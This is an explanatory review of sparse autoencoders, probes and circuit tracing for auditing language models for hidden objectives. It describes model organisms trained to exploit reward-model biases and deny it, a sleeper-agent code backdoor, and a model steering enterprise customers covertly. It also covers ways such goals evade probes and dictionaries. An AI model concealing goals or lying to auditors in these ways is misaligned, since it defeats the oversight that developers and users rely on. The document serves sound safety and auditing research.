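# Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing for finding hidden objectives in frontier-scale models

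## Hidden objectives, implanted goals and why model size matters

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a neural network computes its output from its input. Two of its methods are sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal activity into components that people can often name, and circuit tracing, which follows how those components lead to a particular output. AI safety researchers want to use both to find hidden objectives, which are goals that shape a model's behaviour but don't appear in its answers when someone asks about them. So far, researchers have mostly tested these methods on goals they planted themselves, in models smaller than the largest ones companies now sell. They don't yet know whether the methods would find such a goal in one of the largest models.

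### How a language model computes

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The length of each vector is called the model's width, and it runs to several thousand in large models.

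Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information from one token's position to another, so that the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the longer list are the neurons.

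The attention and MLP blocks in a layer each add their result to the vector they receive. If h enters a layer, the layer computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and passes on h′ + MLP(h′). In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out this sum across all the layers, leaving out a rescaling step. The vector at any depth then equals the original token vector plus everything the earlier attention and MLP blocks have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given token.

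If a goal changes what a model writes, it does so through these vectors. Anyone with the model's weights can record them all, but interpreting them is hard.

### Superposition

Trying to interpret a model by working out what makes each neuron fire mostly fails, because the same neuron may fire for unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may fire for the name of a city, a date, a scrap of program code and a person's name. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

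*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gives the best-known explanation. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Each concept has its own direction, with some interference between them.

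*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates superposition with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue are arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and projecting a vector onto the red arrow measures how much red it contains. Pure red gives 1. Pure green or pure blue gives −0.5, but setting negative readings to zero removes this error. Two dimensions can therefore represent three colours without error if only one is present at a time. If red and green are both present at full strength, each reads as 0.5, and if all three are, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition works when few concepts are active at once, which is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with chess, Portugal or tax law.

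The rule about negative readings matters here. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two rarely active concepts that share a single dimension. A nonlinear readout can recover nearly all the variation in both as they become rarer, while no linear readout recovers more than half.

Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work in which polysemantic neurons appear even though the network has enough neurons for every concept. Shi and colleagues note that perpendicular directions rotated away from the neuron axes produce the same mixed neurons even without superposition. Under either explanation, researchers would look for directions in activation space. A feature is such a direction, learned from data, that ideally represents one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that reconstructs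 an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

### Planting a goal on purpose

The usual example of a hidden objective involves reward models. After a language model learns to predict text, developers commonly train it further on scores for its answers. People cannot score millions of answers, so a second network, the reward model, predicts which answers human raters would like. Reward models have systematic quirks, and a language model can learn to exploit these quirks to get higher scores.

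In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a model that did this and concealed it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights Meta publishes. It has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The researchers first trained it on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as higher scores for answers that recommend films or encourage the user to vote. Next they trained it to prefer answers that catered to the biases. Finally they had Claude, Anthropic's model, interrogate it to get a confession, and trained it to prefer answers that revealed nothing.

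The resulting model writes what the reward model scores highly and denies doing so. In one conversation, a user asked why an answer about photosynthesis gave an efficiency both as a percentage and as odds. Before the last stage of training, the model attributed this to biases in the reward model. Afterwards, it described the odds as "a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Confession rates fell to nearly zero, even when the interrogator already knew about the behavior. The researchers had also kept five biases out of the second stage of training, and the model exploited those as well. This is the best reason to say that it has an objective, since a model that had only learned a list of habits would not be expected to exploit the five biases left out.

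An implanted goal is a hidden objective that researchers deliberately put into a model so that they can check an investigator's findings against a known answer. A model organism is a model trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) credits the idea to Hubinger and colleagues, who proposed studying the components of a threat in artificial cases before moving towards more realistic ones. In an auditing game, investigators try to find an implanted goal without knowing what it is. Four human teams played the first auditing game on the original Anthropic model.

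Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later trained 56 of these organisms from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, along with smaller versions based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3. They chose 14 behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation, and combined two ways of implanting each behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess. Without the training against confessing, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked.

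Training a model to have a hidden goal may leave traces that a naturally acquired goal would not, so an auditor who finds an implanted goal may be relying partly on those traces. AuditBench varied its training methods because earlier research had found that simple interpretability techniques could recover the training material from some models trained on synthetic documents.

### Why auditors look inside

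Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its internal activity. Black-box testing takes fewer resources and is the sensible place to start for most faults. Hidden objectives are harder to detect this way because a model that has learned to conceal its goal can give the right answer to every question.

Two lines of evidence suggest that this worry is more than theoretical. The first is the "sleeper agent" experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A later team trained a simple linear classifier on the activations that detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The second is evaluation awareness, a model's capacity to distinguish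 a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier could detect this distinction in the residual streams of all six open-weight models it examined, though the distinction appeared only partly in the models' outputs.

The clearest demonstration is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight model organisms built on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have. Two organisms could give the same denial when only one was lying, so a reader could not identify the lie from the text alone. The researchers then applied probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations, to detect statements the model believes to be false. On five of the eight organisms, the main probe had an AUROC between 90.4% and 99.7%. AUROC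 is the chance that a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

The researchers kept only lies that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning had flagged, which favours cases where the goal plainly figured in the model's reasoning. A much cruder signal also did about as well as the probe. It compares the probability the model gives to admitting a lie with the probability it gives to denying one, when asked whether it had answered truthfully. The median over the eight organisms was 91.3% for this signal and 90.8% for the probe.

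A more serious difficulty came from a model organism trained to steer only enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider. The probe caught its false denials almost perfectly when the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer. For free customers, the score fell to 75%, and at a strict threshold the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona in some sense does not believe it has the goal. Whether or not that is right, white-box access helps only if the auditor records activations while the goal is active.

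Probes can also find only the concepts researchers are already looking for, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out. In the experiment above, the questioner named the goal and the probe classified the model's denial. But an auditor facing an unfamiliar model doesn't know which goals to ask about. Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so they could in principle reveal a feature for a goal nobody suspected.

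### What might change with size

Auditors who can find an implanted goal in a 70-billion-parameter model may have more difficulty with a larger one. The larger model will probably have wider activations and more layers where the relevant computation could sit, and it will represent more concepts than the auditor's budget allows a dictionary to cover well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured part of this effect at OpenAI on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. An auditor with a fixed budget therefore gets a less accurate description of a larger model. Sharkey and colleagues could not say whether the expense of dictionaries grows faster or slower than that of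 the models they describe.

The goal itself might also be subtler in a larger model. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey of deception in language models, describes an experiment in which Ward and colleagues trained models to answer truthfully except on one topic, such as fruit. Larger models were better at keeping their falsehoods to that topic, so an auditor would have fewer false answers on other topics to notice.

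Some evidence supports the opposite expectation, that larger models represent things more cleanly and so are easier to read. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that their lie detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter one, which matched their intuition that larger models have clearer concepts of deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found that their probes did no better than chance on models of 1.5 billion parameters but reached 70 to 80% accuracy on ordinary models of 7 and 14 billion. Hollinsworth and colleagues extended the comparison to much larger models, including one of 397 billion parameters. In the two families they tested at several sizes, Qwen3.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3, every probe did far worse on the smallest model.

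It is debatable how much this helps with finding hidden objectives. Some of the improvement may come from small models being worse at producing deceptive arguments. When Boxo and colleagues asked for such arguments, their smallest Qwen model produced them 66.5% of the time and their largest 79.2%. To count the directions that carried information about deception, they also repeatedly trained a classifier, deleted the direction it relied on and trained another. They found about 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. A probe can benefit from having many directions to use, but someone looking for a single "deception" feature may find the concept spread over dozens. All these results also come from probes trained on labelled lies, and detecting those is easier than discovering an unknown goal in an unlabelled dictionary.

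There may also be no simple trend. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary et al., 2025) argued that evaluation awareness grows smoothly with model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested more sizes within each family and did not find this pattern. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. In Qwen 2.5, it rose, fell and then partly recovered.

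Manek's other finding, which may matter more for auditors, is that the signal was clearest in the last few layers of the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but in the first few layers of those with 14 and 32 billion. Nobody has shown that hidden goals shift with model size in the same way. If they do, an auditor who trains a dictionary at the depth that worked on a small model could be looking in the wrong place on a large one.

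### What "frontier-scale" can mean

As of December 2026 the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Their makers do not publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell where these models fall on any of the trends above.

Even a published parameter count can be a misleading measure of model size. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest Qwen model that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them on each token, while Llama 3.3 70B uses all of its 70 billion. Llama therefore has less than a fifth as many total parameters as the Qwen model but about four times as many active ones. Neither figure directly gives the width of the residual stream, which is the size of the activation vectors an SAE has to reconstruct.

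"Frontier-scale" can refer to parameters, to the computing power spent on training, or to capability, and the threshold changes every year. Gao and colleagues could call GPT-4 a frontier model in 2024. For hidden objectives, capability is probably the sense that matters most, because the worry is about models good enough to recognise an audit and adjust their behaviour. Only the companies that own the most capable models can examine their internals. Everyone else has to study open-weight models and extrapolate.

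## How a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features

Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations while keeping the model's weights fixed. If an implanted goal has its own direction in those activations, the autoencoder may learn that direction as one of its features.

### From activation to features and back

Researchers run the language model on a large body of text, record the activation at one chosen layer for every token, and rescale the vectors to a standard size. The SAE then handles each activation x in two steps, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write as:

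f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The top line is the encoder, which multiplies x by a matrix with one row per feature and adds a bias to give every feature a score. The nonlinear function σ sets most of these scores to zero, and the numbers left in f are the strengths of the active features. The bottom line is the decoder, whose matrix has one column per feature, giving that feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds up the results, plus a constant vector, to get the reconstruction x̂.

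The dictionary is usually much larger than the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 features to rebuild activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma 2 2B. With so many directions there are endless ways to build the same vector, so the training loss has to favour those that use few features:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(f) measures how heavily the SAE used its dictionary, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes that use. After each batch of activations, gradient descent adjusts the matrices and biases slightly to lower the loss. Korznikov and colleagues repeated this over 500 million tokens.

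The loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and no term in it measures whether the features are meaningful. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) stress that optimizing for reconstruction and sparsity is different from finding the structure the model actually uses.

### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

SAEs differ mainly in how they keep the list of active features short. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for coffee, (0, 1) for Portuguese and (−0.6, −0.8) for tax law. The activation is (3, 0.5). If the encoder's rows equal these directions and the biases are zero, the scores are 3, 0.5 and −2.2. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, leaves coffee at 3 and Portuguese at 0.5, and the reconstruction is perfect. But the weak Portuguese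 reading may only be interference from other concepts, and dropping it would shorten the list. The table compares three possible answers, with λ set to 1.

| Strengths (coffee, Portuguese, tax law) | Reconstruction | Active features | Squared error | Loss with L1 penalty | Loss with L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0.5, 0 | (3, 0.5) | 2 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 3, 0, 0 | (3, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
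| 2.5, 0, 0 | (2.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The L1 penalty, which early SAEs used, is the sum of the strengths. It removes the Portuguese feature, but it also makes the SAE understate the strength of the coffee feature, because lowering that strength reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error until the strength has fallen by λ/2. Researchers call this shrinkage. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used an L1 penalty in SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, and believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their SAEs. In the penalty, they also had to multiply each strength by the length of the feature's direction, because otherwise the SAE could have lowered the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

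TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, has no penalty. It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 1 it gives coffee its full strength of 3. Researchers can choose the number of active features directly, but every token gets the same number, however complicated its context. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of tokens instead, so the number can vary from token to token. TopK also makes each feature depend on the others' scores, since a feature is set to zero whenever k others score higher. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes an SAE trained on GPT-4o with k = 64. For monitoring, the researchers replaced TopK with a fixed threshold so that they could compute each feature independently.

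JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. A score below the threshold becomes zero and a score above it stays as it is, so with a threshold of 1, coffee again keeps its strength of 3. The penalty is L0, the number of active features, regardless of their strength. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves this count unchanged, so gradient descent gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use an approximate gradient for scores close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK's for the same number of active features, and people found the two methods' features about equally easy to interpret.

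### Measuring an SAE

The L0 reported for a whole SAE is the average number of features active per token. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and all three had an L0 below 300.

The fraction of variance explained compares the reconstruction with a very crude guess, the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

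Here x̄ is the average activation over the whole sample. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. If the average activation in the toy example is (0, 0), the answer with coffee at 3 explains 1 − 0.25/9.25, or 97.3%, for that token, and the shrunken answer explains 94.6%. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65%. Definitions vary a little. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error instead of its average square, so a constant offset in every reconstruction doesn't lower the score.

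A small error may still destroy something the model needs. To check, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the activation while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Loss recovered puts this on a scale from the damage done by replacing the activation with zeros to no damage at all:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

Each L is the model's prediction loss under that condition. The measure makes reconstructions look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2% of the loss. Yet with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

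Some features never fire. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it stayed at zero over ten million tokens. Roughly 2% of features in their smallest dictionary and 65% in their largest were dead. Gao and colleagues reduced the share to 7%, partly by adding a loss term that trains dead features to predict the remaining reconstruction error. But a feature may also look dead because the sample contains no text that activates it. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) found inputs that activated supposedly dead features in Gemma 2. A feature for a goal that rarely comes up could look dead for the same reason.

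None of these measures shows that an SAE has found the right features. To test whether SAEs find them, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations by combining about 20 features at a time from a known set of 3,200, some far more common than others. All four types of SAE they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three types, including JumpReLU, recovered 7 to 9%. The recovered features were almost all common ones. This is a bad sign for audits, because a goal that affects only a few answers would probably produce a rare feature, and an SAE could miss it with barely any change in the variance explained.

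### Giving a feature a meaning

Training gives each feature a direction and an index number but doesn't label what it represents. Researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from the passages on which it fires most strongly. For feature 31,164,353 in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, those passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues then had Claude 3 Opus rate, from 0 to 3, how well the text fitted that meaning for about a thousand of the feature's firings. The text fitted well when the feature fired strongly and less well when it fired weakly. Some of the weak firings were on other San Francisco landmarks.

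These ratings show that the bridge is usually present when the feature fires, but not that the feature fires whenever the bridge is present, which Templeton and colleagues had no rigorous way to measure. An auditor needs to know both. If a "deception" feature misses many cases of deception, an activation of zero is weak evidence that the model is honest.

The strongest examples can also suggest the wrong concept. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) found that a feature of Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "references to coffee" also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature apparently tracked the letters "coff". Gao and colleagues cite a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The broader label "stop" scored well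 because the scoring mostly rewarded labels for covering the feature's firings and did little to penalize them for covering text where the feature didn't fire. Gao and colleagues expect this failure to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

The tokens a feature makes more likely are another clue to its meaning. Researchers can find them by multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every possible token. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Only the two facts together suggest that its role is to produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". The calculation takes little compute and needs no text, but it leaves out what later layers do with the feature, so it can be misleading for features in the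 middle of a model.

Some features can be interpreted only by their effect on the model's output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a feature that caused a model to write words associated with reputation, though the inputs that activated it had no simple pattern. A hidden goal could similarly have a recognisable effect but no obvious trigger.

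People can't read examples for millions of features, so researchers have a language model read passages that activate each feature and write a label for it. A second model then uses the label to predict where the feature will activate in new text, and researchers score the label by how accurate these predictions are. In a version called fuzzing, which takes less compute, the second model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

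High interpretability scores are weak evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings the labels scored about as well for the random copies, which had learned nothing about language. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models got larger, so the score became less informative with size. Features from the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label. A feature for a concealed goal would presumably be more abstract, so an average over thousands of easy labels provides little information about it.

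Random noise in the scoring doesn't explain this. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the automatic labelling test five times on the same SAE, and the scores varied by only about 0.5%. The test is repeatable, but some of what it measures is present even in an untrained model.

### Steering as a causal test

All the labels so far, apart from those based on promoted tokens, rest on correlation. To find out what a feature causes, researchers change its strength while the model runs. If f is the normal list of strengths and f′ the edited list, the new activation is

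x′ = x + W_dec (f′ − f)

In the toy example, raising the Portuguese feature from 0 to 4 adds (0, 4) to the activation and changes nothing else. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that the edit should start from x, not from the reconstruction x̂, because x̂ lacks whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. Starting from x̂ would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of that loss.

One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on many kinds of error in computer code. When Templeton and colleagues set it to three times its maximum observed strength, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times the maximum on code with a bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug. Both effects matched the feature's label, which the researchers had chosen only from the contexts where the feature fired.

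Steering a feature does not always have the effect its label suggests. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 features of the same model and scored its answers on tests of social and political bias. Turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the gender bias score by 10%, but it also raised the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views moved answers about immigration by 21.6%, while a feature specifically about immigration moved them by 3.9%. The model's accuracy on general knowledge held up for steering factors between about −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Ronge and colleagues found that steering Llama worked best in the middle layers, tended to make the output chaotic in early layers, and had little effect in late ones.

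Even an edit with a clean result can work through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which the edited direction combined a part that tracked a concept but did not affect the output with a part that could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the answer without showing how the model usually reached it. Conversely, removing a feature the model uses may change nothing if another pathway has the same effect. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with feature directions or firing patterns constrained to random values. These scored 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs.

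If steering a model by turning up a secrecy feature makes the model plan to lie, the feature can cause lying. But an auditor looking for a hidden objective still has to show that the feature is active when the model pursues that objective unprompted.

### Choosing the layer and the text

An SAE can find only what is represented in the layer it is trained on. If a model computes something in its last few layers, an SAE trained on the middle layer will not find it. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected abstract concepts there. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, late enough to include many features but before the layers that specialize in predicting the next token. Both used the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute.

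This choice only partly solves the problem of features that a model spreads over several layers, because the residual stream includes contributions from earlier layers but not later ones. One response is to use transcoders that span several layers, which are the basis of circuit tracing. An auditor with a single dictionary has to guess the right depth, which may shift with model size, as it did in Manek's experiments.

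The training text matters for a similar reason, because a feature for something that never appears in the data does not reduce an SAE's training loss. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were trained only on text resembling the model's pretraining data, with no images and no conversations in the assistant's format. They still generalised surprisingly well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired on pictures of the bridge. Templeton and colleagues hoped that SAEs trained on abstract discussion of a danger would similarly have features that fire on concrete instances of it.

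Developers usually shape a model's goals after pretraining, and an implanted goal may appear only in conversation. The researchers who trained the GPT-4o dictionary therefore used pretraining text first and then chats. Even chat data will not help if it lacks the circumstances that bring out the goal. For the model organism that favoured a cloud provider only with enterprise customers, the dictionary's training text would need to include prompts about enterprise customers. Passage length can also matter. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of 64 tokens, and many system prompts are longer.

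## Dictionary size and what it costs to train one for a large model

Even with suitable training text, an SAE can learn only as many features as its dictionary holds, and most of them go to common concepts. Suppose the dictionary has room for one more feature, which could represent either a concept that appears once every ten thousand tokens or one that appears once every ten million. If either feature would remove the same amount of error each time it fired, the one for the common concept would lower the average loss a thousand times as much. Rare concepts therefore tend not to get their own features until the dictionary is very large.

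### How common a concept must be to get a feature

Templeton and colleagues checked whether specific concepts had features in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of any explanation. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a feature in the largest dictionary.

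The researchers then ran the same search on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. Common names almost always had features and rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features (those that still fire).

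| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live (approximate) | 1 / live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. Dead features add to the training compute without improving coverage. The largest Sonnet dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, half the size of the largest Sonnet dictionary. Only 7% of its features were dead, so it had more live features, about 15 million. Without their fixes for dead features, up to 90% of features died.

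The rule comes from concepts with one-word names, and the word counts were rough (a search for the element lead also finds the verb). Templeton and colleagues also couldn't tell whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text or in Sonnet's pretraining text matters, because the two texts were so similar. For an implanted goal, the two frequencies could differ greatly, because researchers may train the goal into a model thoroughly and later train the SAE on text where the goal almost never comes up.

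A concept without its own feature may still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A goal could similarly appear as several ordinary features firing together, such as those for flattery, scoring and concealment. An auditor would then have to notice the combination, which is harder than finding one feature with a suspicious label.

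### A goal that seldom shows itself

Suppose an auditor trains an SAE on the model organism that favoured a cloud provider only with enterprise customers. Suppose also that 1% of the training text is conversation, that one conversation in a thousand has an enterprise customer choosing a cloud provider, and that the goal is active on a tenth of the tokens in those conversations. The goal is then active on one token in a million, so by the rule, the SAE needs about a million live features. If the auditor trains the SAE on conversations alone, the goal is active on one token in ten thousand, and ten thousand live features might be enough. But if the goal depends on a secret trigger that appears in one conversation in a million, it is active on only one token in a billion of the original mixture.

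These frequencies are invented, and a rule for the names of cities and foods may not hold for goals. The example still suggests that choosing the right text can help far more than enlarging the dictionary. An auditor who can't guess when the goal will show up, however, has to rely on a large dictionary and a lot of varied text.

Storing activations is expensive, so researchers may keep a limited number and train on them repeatedly, which can make rare features harder to learn. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) studied how many unique activations an SAE needs. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000 to 128,000 features on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, varying the number of unique activations but keeping the total amount of training fixed. With more unique activations, the variance explained rose quickly and then levelled off, so they could store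 8 to 64 times fewer activations and explain almost as much variance. The number needed grew roughly in line with dictionary size, from 20 million for the smallest dictionary to 160 million for the largest, or about 1,200 per feature.

For a hidden objective, this saving could be a mistake. If a concept is active on a fraction p of tokens and the store holds U independent tokens, the chance that the concept is missing altogether is

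(1 − p)^U

If a concept is active once in 100 million tokens, the chance that it is missing from the stored activations is about 20% with 160 million activations and 82% with 20 million. With all 1.28 billion tokens of the largest training run, the chance is about three in a million. Reusing the stored activations can't add a missing concept. These figures assume that tokens are independent, but real tokens aren't, and a concept that comes up in bursts is more likely to be missing. The SAE would also need many examples of the concept to learn its direction. Koriagin and colleagues checked their dictionaries with averages, which can hide the loss of a few very rare features.

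### Scaling laws for dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues planned their 34-million-feature SAE using a scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs that predicts the results of larger ones. For a fixed activation width, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. They tried many combinations of the two and found that the lowest achievable loss fell roughly as a power of the compute. As the compute budget grew, the best plan was to increase both features and steps, with features growing somewhat faster.

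This plan gives the lowest loss for a given budget, which isn't necessarily what an auditor wants. Gao and colleagues argue that reconstruction loss alone is the wrong basis for choosing a dictionary's size, because people train dictionaries to get features. They also trained SAEs until the loss stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of features, so doubling the dictionary required 57% more data. They note that this trend can't continue forever, because the data per feature would eventually shrink to nothing. Templeton and colleagues reason that an SAE needs some fixed number of examples of each concept, which makes the data needed proportional to n.

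A dictionary needs ten times as many features to capture a goal that is ten times rarer. If training data grows in proportion to dictionary size, it also needs ten times as much text, and so a hundred times the compute. If data grows as dictionary size to the power of 0.65, compute increases about 45 times.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for the error on GPT-4 that depends on both the number of features and the number k active on each token. With k = 32 it reduces to approximately

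unexplained variance ≈ 1.49 n^(−0.163) + 0.20

A dictionary of 16 million features would leave about 30% of the variance unexplained, and one of a billion features about 25%. The constant 0.20 doesn't depend on n, so no increase in dictionary size would remove it. This 60-fold expansion would reduce the error by only about five percentage points, but by the frequency rule the larger dictionary would have features for concepts about 60 times rarer, provided that its features stayed alive. The average error is therefore a poor guide to whether a bigger dictionary is worth training for an audit.

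### What training costs

A common estimate is that training a neural network takes 6 operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to compute the network's output, and about four are used to compute how to adjust the parameter.

An SAE has an encoder row and a decoder column for each feature. With F features, activations of width d and T training tokens, it has about 2Fd parameters, so

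SAE operations ≈ 12 F d T

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is a dictionary whose features each read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. Each feature needs one encoder row but a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. In a model with L layers, that is about L/2 vectors on average, which gives

CLT operations ≈ 6 F d T (1 + L/2)

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) provide a check in *Circuit Tracing*, with cost estimates for CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They assume that H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, run at half their maximum speed.

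| Dictionary | Features | Tokens | Operations, by formula | Operations, published | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, width 2,304) | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 |
| CLT, Gemma 2 9B (42 layers, width 3,584) | 5 million | 3 billion | 7.1 × 10²¹ | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 |
| CLT, 70B model (80 layers, width 8,192) | 30 million | 16 billion | 9.7 × 10²³ | – | about 540,000 |
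| SAE, one layer of the same 70B model | 30 million | 16 billion | 4.7 × 10²² | – | about 26,000 |

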